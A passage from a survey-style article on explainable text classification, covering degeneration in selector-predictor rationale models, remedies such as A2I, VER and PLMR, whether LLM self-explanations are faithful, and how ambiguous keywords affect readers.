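Here Z is the rationale, Y the true label and Ŷ the predicted one. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known, so it is lower when the rationale is more informative. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct label probabilities given that rationale. Training pushes the selector to lower the sum of the two terms, although only H(Y | Z) measures the quality of the rationale.

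Suppose "superb" leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the label and "acting" leaves 0.5. If the predictor has rarely received "superb", its error on that word might add 0.7 bits, compared with 0.1 for "acting". The totals are 0.9 and 0.6, so the selector keeps choosing "acting", the less informative word.

Liu, Deng and colleagues found signs of this in a standard selector-predictor model trained on beer reviews rated for appearance. After about 100 passes through the data, the rationales changed by only about 4% between training steps, or at most two tokens per review. Their overlap with human rationales did not improve after that. Accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on the validation reviews.

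On three sets of hotel reviews, they also gave the trained predictor human rationales in place of the selector's, and its accuracy was sometimes much lower. They conclude that the predictor had not learned to handle the best rationales, but this assumes that the human rationales were the most informative. Carton and colleagues found human rationales that omitted necessary words, which could also lower the predictor's accuracy.

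In this account, the selector explores widely at first, finds some fairly good words rather than pure noise, and then narrows its choices too soon. Stalled validation accuracy is a useful warning sign of this problem, whereas a code can work just as well on new reviews. But Yu and colleagues also describe codes that overfit the training data, so the two problems are not always easy to distinguish.

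### Failure rates with pretrained language models

Most early work on selector-predictor models used small recurrent networks, such as GRUs, which read a text one token at a time. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that larger pretrained models chose worse words. On beer reviews rated for aroma, the basic model of Lei and colleagues agreed less with human rationales when it used BERT (an F1 score of 32.0) than when it used a single-layer GRU (41.8).

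They then counted how often the model failed outright. A text counts as a failure if it meets three conditions:

- The predictor gives the correct label.
- The rationale contains at most a share θ₁ of the tokens that people marked.
- At least a share θ₂ of the rationale consists of meaningless tokens, such as punctuation marks, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions.

With BERT and rationales of about 20% of the text, the failure rates were as follows:

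| Human-marked tokens found | At least 30% meaningless | At least 40% meaningless | At least 50% meaningless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 20% | 47.71% | 30.74% | 12.40% |
| At most 30% | 69.75% | 44.93% | 17.48% |

Yuan and colleagues report significantly lower rates for the GRU version. The rates for BERT range from 12% to 70% depending on the thresholds, and the looser thresholds are easy to meet. One of their sample reviews contains the words "i found the smell of the beer to have a nice aroma". Five of these twelve words are pronouns, articles or prepositions, not counting "to", so this relevant passage is 42% "meaningless". A random fifth of a review would contain about a fifth of the human-marked tokens on average. The looser thresholds therefore mostly identify rationales that are little better than random. The last column, where at least half the rationale is meaningless,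 is stronger evidence that the model favoured such tokens, but not proof, because ordinary sentences can reach that share too.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the selector picks these words because BERT's token vectors become too similar. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and by the last layer, they say, the selector can't easily distinguish "aroma" from "the". To test this, they added up the variances of the vectors' components across each sentence. In BERT and two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total was much smaller in the final layer than in the other layers. They argue that this similarity makes the selector more likely to choose meaningless tokens early on, and that a powerful predictor then overfits them. The measurements show that the vectors become more alike, but not that this caused the failures.

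### Controlling the unselected text

Yu and colleagues' remedy for degeneration starts from the words that the selector leaves out. If a rationale consists only of "bored" as a code for positive, the rest of the review still contains "superb" and everything else that reveals the label. They therefore add a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector incurs a penalty when this succeeds:

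penalty = max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the minimum gap the designer wants between them. Suppose h is 0.5. With the code, both predictors can do well. If each has a loss of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. If the selector chooses "superb", "never" and "bored" instead, the loss might be 0.2 for the predictor and 0.7 for the complement predictor, which makes the penalty zero.

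Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is an optimal solution to their training objective if it is sufficient and compact and the remaining text contains too little information to predict the label. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a rationale. They also assume that one exists, which is doubtful for a long review with dozens of opinions, since a short rationale can't contain them all.

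In their tests, the complement predictor improved both accuracy and rationale quality. For the cloudy beer, the introspective selector and complement predictor together selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which a reader would easily recognise as a complaint.

### Adversarial selection and shared encoders

Another way to prevent a code is to make it unreliable, which Chang and colleagues (2019) did with a class-wise game between networks. For the positive class, one selector looks for positive evidence in positive reviews, while a second looks for positive evidence in negative reviews. A third network has to tell which kind of review each selection came from. A full stop is useless as a sign of a positive review because the second selector can find one in any negative review, but it will have more trouble finding "superb". As Liu, Deng and colleagues note, the method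 produces both positive and negative rationales, so a reader can see the evidence for each label.

A2I, a method from Liu, Niu and colleagues, uses a similar idea. It adds a second selector, the attacker, to an ordinary selector-predictor model. The attacker learns to choose tokens that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give each label a probability of 50% for the attacker's selections, so the full stop no longer signals a positive label.

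This could also weaken real clues, since a negative review may contain "superb". Liu, Niu and colleagues show that the damage is limited. Suppose the selector chooses "superb" in n positive reviews and the attacker chooses it in n negative ones. The predictor's target for the positive probability is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so it learns to output the average, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If "superb" is rarer in negative reviews, the probability is higher.

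The attacker reached a very high success rate against ordinary models, and about 50% against models trained with A2I. Liu, Niu and colleagues take the first result as proof that the ordinary predictors had learned trivial patterns. But the attacker may sometimes have selected real opinions, such as "thin" from the film review, or praise for a beer's taste when the label concerned its appearance. The second result partly follows from the training, which teaches the predictor to favor no label when given the attacker's selections.

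A simpler remedy is for the selector and predictor to share an encoder, the part of a network that turns tokens into vectors. Ordinary models give each its own encoder, but FR, a method from 2022, uses one for both. The predictor is then less able to learn its own meaning for a full stop, because the same encoder also has to represent the full text for the selector.

The table gives the F1 scores that Liu, Niu and colleagues report for agreement with human rationales on beer reviews. All four models used GRUs and selected about 20% of the text.

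| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic selector-predictor | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| Basic with A2I | 76.2 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| Shared encoder (FR) | 80.2 | 69.4 | 51.7 |
| Shared encoder with A2I | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |

The shared encoder greatly improved results on aroma but worsened them on palate. A2I improved every score in the table, by at most five points. Its largest gain on beer reviews was nine points, for appearance with 10% of the text. Each of these results comes from a single random seed, a weakness because selector-predictor models are sensitive to the seed.

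Liu, Deng and colleagues later compared A2I with a basic model whose settings they had tuned, using rationales that covered about 15% of the text. A2I scored 0.3 to 4.6 points higher across six datasets, with a gain of less than one point on four of them. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that careful tuning of the basic model can achieve part of a remedy's apparent gain.

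### Training the predictor on more than one selection

Solving the lock-in problem requires a predictor that can also handle rationales the selector has not chosen yet. Liu, Deng and colleagues first tried the most direct solution, which was to train a predictor on random selections, redrawn in each pass through the data, and then train a selector to suit it. This failed completely. On average, people had marked only about 18% of the tokens in these reviews as relevant, so most of what the predictor received had nothing to do with the label.

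The failure also helps explain the 95% accuracy on random tokens in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. If the selected tokens there stayed largely the same during training, the predictor could memorise them, which is much harder when the selection changes every time.

Their compromise, VER, keeps most of the selector's choices. During training only, it gives each selected token a 30% chance of being replaced by a random unselected token from the same text. If the rationale is "superb", "never", "acting", the predictor might receive "superb", "bored", "acting" instead, and so learn from a combination that the selector did not choose. The rationale stays the same length.

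VER raised agreement with human rationales over the basic model on all six datasets. The F1 score rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for beer appearance and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate, but only from 46.8 to 48.0 for hotel service. The paper claims gains of up to 6.6 points over recent methods, but the largest gain in its main results over the best competing method for each dataset is 4.9 points. VER also made the predictor more accurate when given human rationales, which supports the idea that limited training was part of the problem.

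An earlier method, NIR, replaces tokens that are probably irrelevant with meaningful words from the whole dataset's vocabulary. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out that if the selector chooses a comma and NIR replaces it with "delicious", the new word may improve the prediction, and training then rewards the selector for choosing the comma.

Other recent proposals change the training more fundamentally. Ruggeri and Signorelli argue that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking, and they use a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. They describe their architecture, GenSPP, as the first without interlocking. The usual training criterion rewards a rationale for its mutual information with the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) replaces it with the size of the predictor's final-layer vector, as a measure of how much the network uses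 the selected tokens.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) proposes REKD, a method in which a selector-predictor model learns from a teacher model's selections and predictions as well as from its own attempts. This guides the selector more directly than the final label alone, which should help early in training. But a teacher that selects poor rationales could pass the same fault on to the student.

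### Adapting the remedies to pretrained models

Remedies that work for small networks may not work for BERT. Hu and Yu's method, from *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (2024), uses an extra module to guide the selection. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, it scored 56.5 for aroma with a three-layer GRU and 38.4 with BERT. The shared encoder's score fell from 53.7 to 39.5.

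Yuan and colleagues therefore designed a method, PLMR, to work around the similarity of BERT's final vectors. It uses BERT's earlier layers, where the vectors differ more, as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. Some of the earlier layers also discard irrelevant tokens step by step, so that the remaining tokens absorb less information from them. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and an additional loss term compares this prediction with the one based on the rationale to keep the predictor from overfitting bad rationales.

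With 10% of the text selected, PLMR's F1 scores were 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for aroma and 50.2 for palate. The basic model with BERT scored 25.2, 32.0 and 29.7, and the best earlier method with BERT scored 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1. PLMR's gains are the largest of any remedy discussed here. Without the full-text comparison, it still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the improvement came from the new selector. Yuan and colleagues did not repeat their count of failures for PLMR, so the reduction in meaningless tokens is unmeasured.

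The design may also make rationales unfaithful, because a model could select sensible words but base its prediction on others. Yuan and colleagues state that the predictor uses only the rationale, and their formula gives it only the selected tokens. But if the later layers receive those tokens as vectors from the earlier layers, as the division of a single network suggests, the vectors already contain information from the surrounding words. The vector for "acting" could then carry the effect of "superb", even if "superb" is not in the rationale.

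### Why a causal path is not yet an explanation

A rationale can cause the predictor's output without explaining the model's decision. In the example by Zheng and colleagues, an opaque classifier chooses the label before the selector picks any words. Different words would have led the predictor to a different label, but the selected words don't explain why the model as a whole chose the original label.

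The introspective selector of Yu and colleagues also classifies the full text first and then selects words to match the result. The complement predictor pushes it to select informative words, but it still chooses the label first. If the opaque classifier had relied on the word "acting", the selector could still pass "superb" to the predictor, which would reach the same label. Liu, Niu and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that Zheng and colleagues showed that degeneration is more complicated than earlier researchers had thought and that some remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent it.

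How serious this is depends on what the rationale is for. Liu, Niu and colleagues want it to explain the connection between texts and labels in a dataset, not the output of a particular model. For that purpose, "superb" is a good rationale for a positive review and a full stop is a bad one, regardless of where in the model the decision was made. But someone who wants to dispute a decision needs to know what led to it. A full stop that serves as a code at least looks suspicious, while "superb" could serve as a code without raising suspicion. Measuring agreement with human rationales, the main test of these remedies, wouldn't reveal this.

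## Do rationales given by large language models avoid these faults?

A language model asked why it called a review positive will probably name a word like "superb" rather than a full stop, because it was trained on human writing, which is full of reasons for opinions. But it might name "superb" even if "acting" had decided the label. Researchers have therefore compared such self-explanations with attributions for the same model, but disagree about which are more faithful.

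### Agreement with people on three tasks

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, compared both kinds of explanation with human rationales. The revised version of their study covers four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. The models judged the sentiment of short reviews in English, Danish and Italian, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked climate claims. They also picked out the parts of the text that supported their answers, without being given worked examples.

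Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which the two rationales agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rationale had kept its length but its tokens had been picked at random. Suppose a person marks "superb", "never" and "bored" in the sixteen-token review, and a model names "acting", "superb" and "bored". They agree on 14 tokens, so pₒ is 0.875. But 12 of those are tokens that neither marked, and pₑ is 0.695. Kappa is therefore 0.18 / 0.305, or about 0.59.

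Agreement depended strongly on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. This is plausible because a short review has only a few words that express an opinion, while a long article may have a dozen passages that each justify the label. Low agreement on an article therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's rationale is poor.

### Fewer stop words, more structural tokens

A language model's input includes the instruction, line breaks and special markers, such as one for the beginning of the text, as well as the text it has to classify. An attribution method can score any of these, whereas a model asked to name parts of an article will normally choose only from the article.

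Brandl and Eberle found that attribution scores often peaked on structural tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker. This marker is in every input, like the full stops that some methods selected in e-SNLI, so readers can't learn from it why two articles received different labels, even if the model's computation depends on it.

Stop words show the opposite pattern. They made up 12–25% of the attribution rationales, compared with 34–39% of the human rationales, 35–38% of the self-explanations and 38% of the whole corpus. People and models therefore selected stop words about as often as random selection would, while the attribution methods selected far fewer. A general preference for frequent words can't explain this pattern.

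The self-explanations contained so many stop words partly because the instruction in the prompt was to give parts of the text, not single words. Anyone who selects "the acting is superb" also selects "the" and "is". A high share of stop words can therefore indicate readable phrases.

The low share of stop words may also make attributions look better than they are. If 40% of a rationale consisted of structural tokens and the rest were drawn at random from the article, where 38% of tokens are stop words, stop words would make up only 0.60 × 38%, or 23%, of the rationale. That is within the observed range, even though such a method would do nothing to avoid stop words. The counts also cover only the top 5% of tokens in some of the forced-labour articles, so they are weak evidence about short reviews.

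### How the order of masking affects the result

To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the tokens of each rationale step by step and recorded how the model's output changed. Self-explanations did better than attributions in this test, but the two were not tested under equal conditions.

A self-explanation is an unranked set of words, so the researchers had to decide which to mask first. They ranked the tokens greedily, by their measured effect on the model. Suppose that masking "superb" lowers the positive probability by 0.30, "never" by 0.20 and "acting" by 0.05, and that these effects add up. In greedy order, the total fall is 0.30 after one step, 0.50 after two and 0.55 after three, an average of 0.45. In random order, the average is 0.37. The words are the same in both cases, so the higher average comes entirely from the researchers' measurements, which were not part of the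 model's answer. An attribution method has to supply its own order, and its average fall is smaller if it ranks "acting" first.

Brandl and Eberle also tried a random order, and the effect was weaker. The greedy result therefore shows that self-explanations include influential tokens, but it doesn't show that the models could identify which of their chosen tokens mattered most.

The test also left out the climate claims and every text that a model had labelled incorrectly. Correct predictions are the easier case, as in the guessing tests with people, because an explanation based only on the text can do well on them. The first version of the study made a more modest claim, that self-explanations were about as faithful as attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation.

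### Importance scores written by ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to give a score between −1 and 1 to every word and punctuation mark in 100 sentences from SST, either before or after it gave the label. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction, and found that no method was clearly best.

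| Scores from | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency, label first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT and LIME score similarly on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better, even though the methods disagreed a lot about which words were important. Huang and colleagues suggest that these metrics may be unable to separate good explanations from bad ones here, or that all three methods are mediocre.

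The first explanation seems likely, because the metrics relied on a confidence value that ChatGPT wrote, such as 0.8. The researchers had no access to the underlying probabilities, and deleting a single word often left the written value unchanged. ChatGPT's importance scores were also coarse. Sentences had 18 words on average, but only about three different scores when ChatGPT wrote the scores before the label and six when it wrote the label first.

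Some of these scores look sensible. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave zero to "that", "of", "and" and the full stop. Another review calls it "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "never" −0.5 and even "It" 0.5. The scores for the sentence add up to +2.3, but ChatGPT then labelled it negative. Unlike SHAP values, these scores don't have to add up to the prediction, but they still look more like entries in a sentiment dictionary than an account of how the model handled the negation.

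Under a second prompt, ChatGPT had to list only the most important words, ordered from the most positive sentiment to the least positive. This order concerns the review's sentiment rather than what influenced the model. When ChatGPT gave the label first, these words had slightly better sufficiency than LIME's (0.25 against 0.26) but worse comprehensiveness (0.11 against 0.18).

Asking ChatGPT for an explanation also made it less accurate, so the explanations come from a somewhat worse classifier than the one a user would get without asking for them. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it only had to give a label, but 85% when it wrote the scores first and 88% when it wrote them afterwards. The main advantage of its explanations was that it produced the scores together with the label, while LIME needed about 20 minutes and an average of 183 altered copies per sentence.

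### Do the models imitate human judgement?

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three small models (two versions of Gemma and one of Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters). The models classified 200 food recall titles by type of hazard and 200 short extracts from film reviews by sentiment.

Self-explanations correlated with human rationales on both tasks. On food recalls they also correlated with gradient times input, but on film reviews they correlated with none of the three attribution methods. Randl and colleagues think the agreement on food recalls was indirect. A recall title usually has only one or two words that indicate the hazard, such as "salmonella", and any reasonable method will find them. The evidence in a film review is more spread out, so two methods can easily highlight different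 words.

Randl and colleagues masked 20% of the tokens at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. If an explanation is faithful, masking in reverse order should leave the prediction unchanged for as long as possible. Self-explanations and human rationales both did better than attributions on this reverse test. Randl and colleagues do not conclude that either was more faithful, because the attribution methods often gave high scores to punctuation, which the models may have used.

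The human annotators were explaining the correct label and had no information about the models, but masking the words they chose still affected the models' predictions. Randl and colleagues therefore argue that self-explanations do well because they mimic human judgement. If so, an explanation can score well on masking tests by identifying informative words, even if the model produced it without any access to its own computation.

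*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks, came to a similar conclusion. The self-explanations largely agreed with people but did not fully follow the models' decisions, and the paper describes the explanations as a "guess" based on training data.

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* had GPT assign token scores for a separate classifier that assessed the rigour of medical studies, so GPT was guessing at another model's behaviour rather than explaining its own. GPT consistently defined importance correctly, as the change in the predicted probability, but its scores were less faithful than those of SHAP and integrated gradients. Some of the tokens that it marked as evidence against rigour raised the classifier's probability of rigour.

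### Evidence in favour of attributions

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, concluded that attributions were more faithful than self-explanations, contrary to Brandl and Eberle. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies from which a model must infer a medical occupation. For each text, including those with wrong predictions, they asked the model for as many words as people had marked, masked those words, and recorded how often the predicted label changed.

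At first, the test hardly worked on e-SNLI and FEVER. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for over 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, and for Llama 2 and Mistral, masking every word never changed the answer. No rationale can do well on this test if masking the whole text leaves the label unchanged. On FEVER, masking random words changed 12.7% of Llama 3's labels, but masking all the words changed only 1.3%.

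Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the three open-weight models on each task, which made them far more accurate on e-SNLI and FEVER. The models were already 83% to 90% accurate on MedicalBios without fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed after masking, for e-SNLI after fine-tuning and for MedicalBios before it. "Best attribution" is the highest result among attention weights, the plain gradient and gradient times input.

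| Dataset and model | Self-explanation | Best attribution | Random words | Human rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 19.3 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 44.0 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 15.9 | 50.5 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

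On e-SNLI, the self-explanations of Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words. After fine-tuning, the best attribution method beat the self-explanation in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though some gaps were tiny. For Llama 3 on MedicalBios, the gap was about three biographies.

Two problems make the e-SNLI gap hard to interpret. Models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, so the test may have masked fewer words for self-explanations than for attributions. Fine-tuning also improved classification but may have made the models worse at answering a separate question about which words were important. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, the overlap between self-explanations and human rationales fell from an F1 score of 43 to 30 after fine-tuning, while the overlap for gradient times input rose from 45 to 49. By contrast, the one-word training in *Investigating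 Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* computes the loss only from the explanation, not from the label.

The results on MedicalBios before fine-tuning are not affected by low accuracy or damaged explanations. Attributions were clearly better than self-explanations for Mistral and Llama 2, but clearly worse for Llama 3. The test used only about a hundred biographies, but its results fit those of Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024). In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, they tested whether models' own predictions were consistent with their explanations, and found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. On sentiment, for example, naming important words worked best for Mistral, while Llama 2 did better when it rewrote the text to change the label. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low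 accuracy caused such differences in earlier work, but it can't be the whole explanation, since their own models differed on a task that all of them did well.

The studies also disagree about which explanations are closer to human rationales. In the first version of Brandl and Eberle's study, self-explanations were closer, and Randl and colleagues found the same. In Fayyaz and colleagues' results before fine-tuning, an attribution method was closest in five of nine combinations, but self-explanations were closest for all three models on MedicalBios. On FEVER, the self-explanations overlapped with human rationales less than random words did. The random words' F1 score of 34 implies that people had marked about a third of the text. A model would have had to list all those words one by one, so the low overlap may be due more to the format than to the choice of evidence.

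I would give the MedicalBios comparison more weight than the e-SNLI one, and neither supports a general ranking.

### Asking for an edit, and newer models

A user can also ask a model to change as few words as possible in a text so that the model would label it differently. The changed words serve as a rationale, which anyone can check by giving the edited text back to the model. In the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, the edits changed the label for 94% to 95% of the film-review extracts with the two larger models, but for only 11% to 41% of the food recalls. Llama 3 sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "E. coli", which changed the important word but not the label, because both are biological hazards.

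*Mind the Gap* deals with such failures by generating several different edits and keeping one that works. If each attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, five attempts would give at least one valid edit 93% of the time. In its experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

An edit that changes the model's label can still be uninformative if it changes more than necessary. If a model rewrites the whole review as a complaint, readers can't tell whether "superb" or "acting" decided the original label. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that frontier models usually changed their own label, but with edits far from minimal. When the prompt insisted on a minimal edit, the edits were often too small to change the label.

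Larger models seem to avoid these faults better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), their edits more often changed the models' own decisions and more often involved the words that people had marked. However, prompts that used a rationale to guide the edit made the results shorter and closer to human rationales but less faithful, so the wording of a prompt can make an explanation more convincing and less accurate.

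These results concern edits and don't establish that larger models are also better at listing the words behind a prediction. A short search found no 2026 study that counts stop words or structural tokens in the rationales of current frontier models, and the figures for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters may not apply to frontier models. Outside researchers will find it hard to repeat the comparison with attributions if a company offers its model only through an interface that provides no gradients, like ChatGPT's in 2023. They can still use LIME or occlusion, but may then have to rely on confidence values that the model wrote itself, as Huang and colleagues did.

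## What makes a rationale ambiguous, and what does ambiguity do to it?

Sensible words chosen by a language model can still leave a reader unsure which label they support. This can happen for three reasons. The same word may occur in texts with different labels (label ambiguity). A word may have several meanings, and a keyword list removes the context that would show which one applies (sense ambiguity). Finally, people may disagree about which label fits the text, even after reading all of it (a disputed label).

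### Words that occur with several labels

Label ambiguity is the entropy of the label given the word:

H(Y | w) = − Σ P(y | w) log₂ P(y | w)

Here P(y | w) is the share of texts containing the word w that have the label y, and the sum runs over all labels. If 90% of the reviews that contain "superb" are positive, the entropy of "superb" is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. A word that occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels.

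These values are hard to interpret without knowing the entropy of the labels themselves. If 90% of all reviews are positive, "the" also has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, although it reveals nothing about the label. In a balanced collection, "the" and topic words such as "film" have about 1 bit, so generic tokens are label-ambiguous almost by definition. Rare words can look less ambiguous than they are. A word that occurs in only one review has an entropy of zero because that review has only one label.

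The entropies of single words also don't determine the ambiguity of a whole rationale. "Never" may appear often in both positive and negative reviews and "bored" mostly in negative ones, but "never bored" almost always expresses praise.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that people will understand a word either. In the newsgroup data, "posting" pointed to "Atheism" 99% of the time. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so by this measure it is much clearer than "superb".

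An explanation method can add ambiguity of its own by presenting the same words as evidence for different labels. AIM, the trained explainer from Vo and colleagues, produces a separate keyword list for each label. On film reviews, its positive and negative lists shared 0.4% of their words, compared with 16% for LIME and 92% for FI, which scores words with an information measure. For one review, FI selected the same ten words for both labels, including "poor", "unfortunately" and "slow". "Poor" is not very ambiguous in a film review, so the ambiguity came from the method. On news articles with four topics, the overlap was 9% for AIM and 51% for LIME. Vo and colleagues suspect that AIM's overlap rose because some articles are hard to assign to one topic.

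### Words with several senses

One keyword list in the student survey by Vo and colleagues was "awful, bad, bad, bad, horrible, grade, turkey, instead, reason, dialog". "Turkey" can mean a bird, a country or a failed film, but the other words make it obvious that the reviewer disliked the film. Another list contained "ridiculous", "no" and "positive". A reader can't tell whether "positive" means favourable or certain, or whether "no" reversed it. An ambiguous word therefore doesn't always hide the label, and its ambiguity matters more when the neighbouring keywords don't clarify it.

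Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020), in *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, define this ambiguity as uncertainty about the meaning m when only the word form w is known:

H(M | W = w) = − ∫ p(m | w) log₂ p(m | w) dm

This has the same form as the entropy for labels, with meanings in place of labels. Nobody knows the probabilities of the meanings, so Pimentel and colleagues estimate the entropy in two ways. The first estimate is the logarithm of the number of senses WordNet lists, which gives 2 bits for a word with four senses. This estimate assumes that all senses are equally common. If one of the four accounted for 97% of uses and the others for 1% each, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits.

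The second estimate uses BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Pimentel and colleagues collected these vectors from a million Wikipedia sentences per language and measured each word's spread as ½ log₂ det(2πeΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word's vectors. This is an upper bound on the entropy. The estimate requires no dictionary, but it counts variations in use that few people would call separate senses. For English, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.40.

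### Do frequent words have more senses?

If frequent words have more senses, a method that favours them will tend to produce keywords that are unclear without context. Pimentel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, which found that a word's frequency correlates with its number of WordNet senses. They add that two later studies questioned the explanation for such patterns, which might arise solely from how a language combines sounds.

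Their own results are consistent with this. In six languages, they predicted the spread of a word's BERT vectors from its frequency and its number of WordNet senses. In all six, more frequent words had more widely spread vectors, even with the number of senses held constant. In English, an increase of one standard deviation in frequency was associated with an increase of 0.21 standard deviations in spread.

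Two problems weaken this evidence. First, dictionary makers may find more senses for common words because they have more examples of them, and the number of examples also affects the BERT estimate. Second, WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so the results apply to words like "film" and "work" but not to "the", "of" or the full stop, which are the most typical generic tokens.

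Pimentel and colleagues found that ambiguous words tend to appear in contexts that make them easy to predict. With the BERT estimate, this held in all 18 languages tested, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.55. The same model estimated both ambiguity and predictability, which may have inflated these correlations. With WordNet, the relationship held in five of six languages but was much weaker (−0.07 in English). They conclude that speakers compensate for ambiguity by making the context more informative. If so, keyword lists do the most damage to ambiguous words, because the lists remove the context that those words depend on.

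This inference is reasonable, but the study didn't show anyone words without their context. The full argument is that explanation methods favour frequent words, frequent words have many senses, and words with many senses confuse readers. Evidence for the first step is mixed, and the last step is untested. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Treviso and Martins, whose study is described next, counted the senses of the selected keywords to see whether words with more senses left more readers undecided.

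### When keywords don't settle the label

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation as a message. An explainer sends some words from the text, and a reader, either a person or a simple model, tries to recover the classifier's prediction from those words alone. Treviso and Martins found some of the messages very ambiguous, so they gave their human readers a box to tick when unsure.

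The experiment used 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI, with two annotators for each task. The selected words appeared in random order as a word cloud. For sentence pairs, annotators saw the whole second sentence but only selected words from the first. In the table, "match" is how often the annotators' answers agreed with the classifier's prediction. For human rationales, it is how often the answers agreed with the true label, because that is the label people had explained.

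| Words selected by | Film reviews: unsure | Film reviews: match | Sentence pairs: unsure | Sentence pairs: match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | 5% | 89% | 25% | 73% |
| Gradient × input | 17% | 74% | 32% | 66% |
| Attention weights | 23% | 89% | 25% | 72% |
| Model of Lei and colleagues | 25% | 79% | 24% | 75% |
| Jointly trained explainer | 12% | 97% | 65% | 58% |
| People | – | – | 34% | 83% |

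Across all the methods tested, annotators were unsure about 14% of the film reviews and 31% of the sentence pairs. This fits the tasks, since a word like "superb" suggests an opinion on its own, whereas the relation between two sentences often depends on who did what. Annotators were unsure about a third of the pairs even when they saw words that people had chosen as reasons, so a good selection can become ambiguous without its context.

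The "unsure" box is a rough measure, though. Erasure repeatedly picks the word with the most attention and blanks it out. On film reviews, its selections overlapped with those of plain attention by 85% on average, and annotators matched the classifier equally often with both. Yet they were unsure about 5% of the reviews with one method and 23% with the other. There were only two annotators, so this gap may reflect how they used the box more than the words they saw.

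Longer lists were not necessarily clearer, since more words can bring in evidence for the other label. The model of Lei and colleagues selected 39 words per film review on average and left annotators unsure twice as often as the jointly trained explainer, which selected fewer than three. When the reader was a simple model, its success rose as the list grew but fell when the list became too long.

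The jointly trained explainer learned to select words while a simple model learned to recover the classifier's predictions from them. On sentence pairs, this model recovered 93.5% of the predictions, but people recovered only 58% and were unsure about 65% of the pairs. An explanation can therefore be clear to the model trained to read it but ambiguous to a person. Treviso and Martins had tried to keep the explainer from using meaningless codes by banning stop words and usually hiding the classifier's prediction from it.

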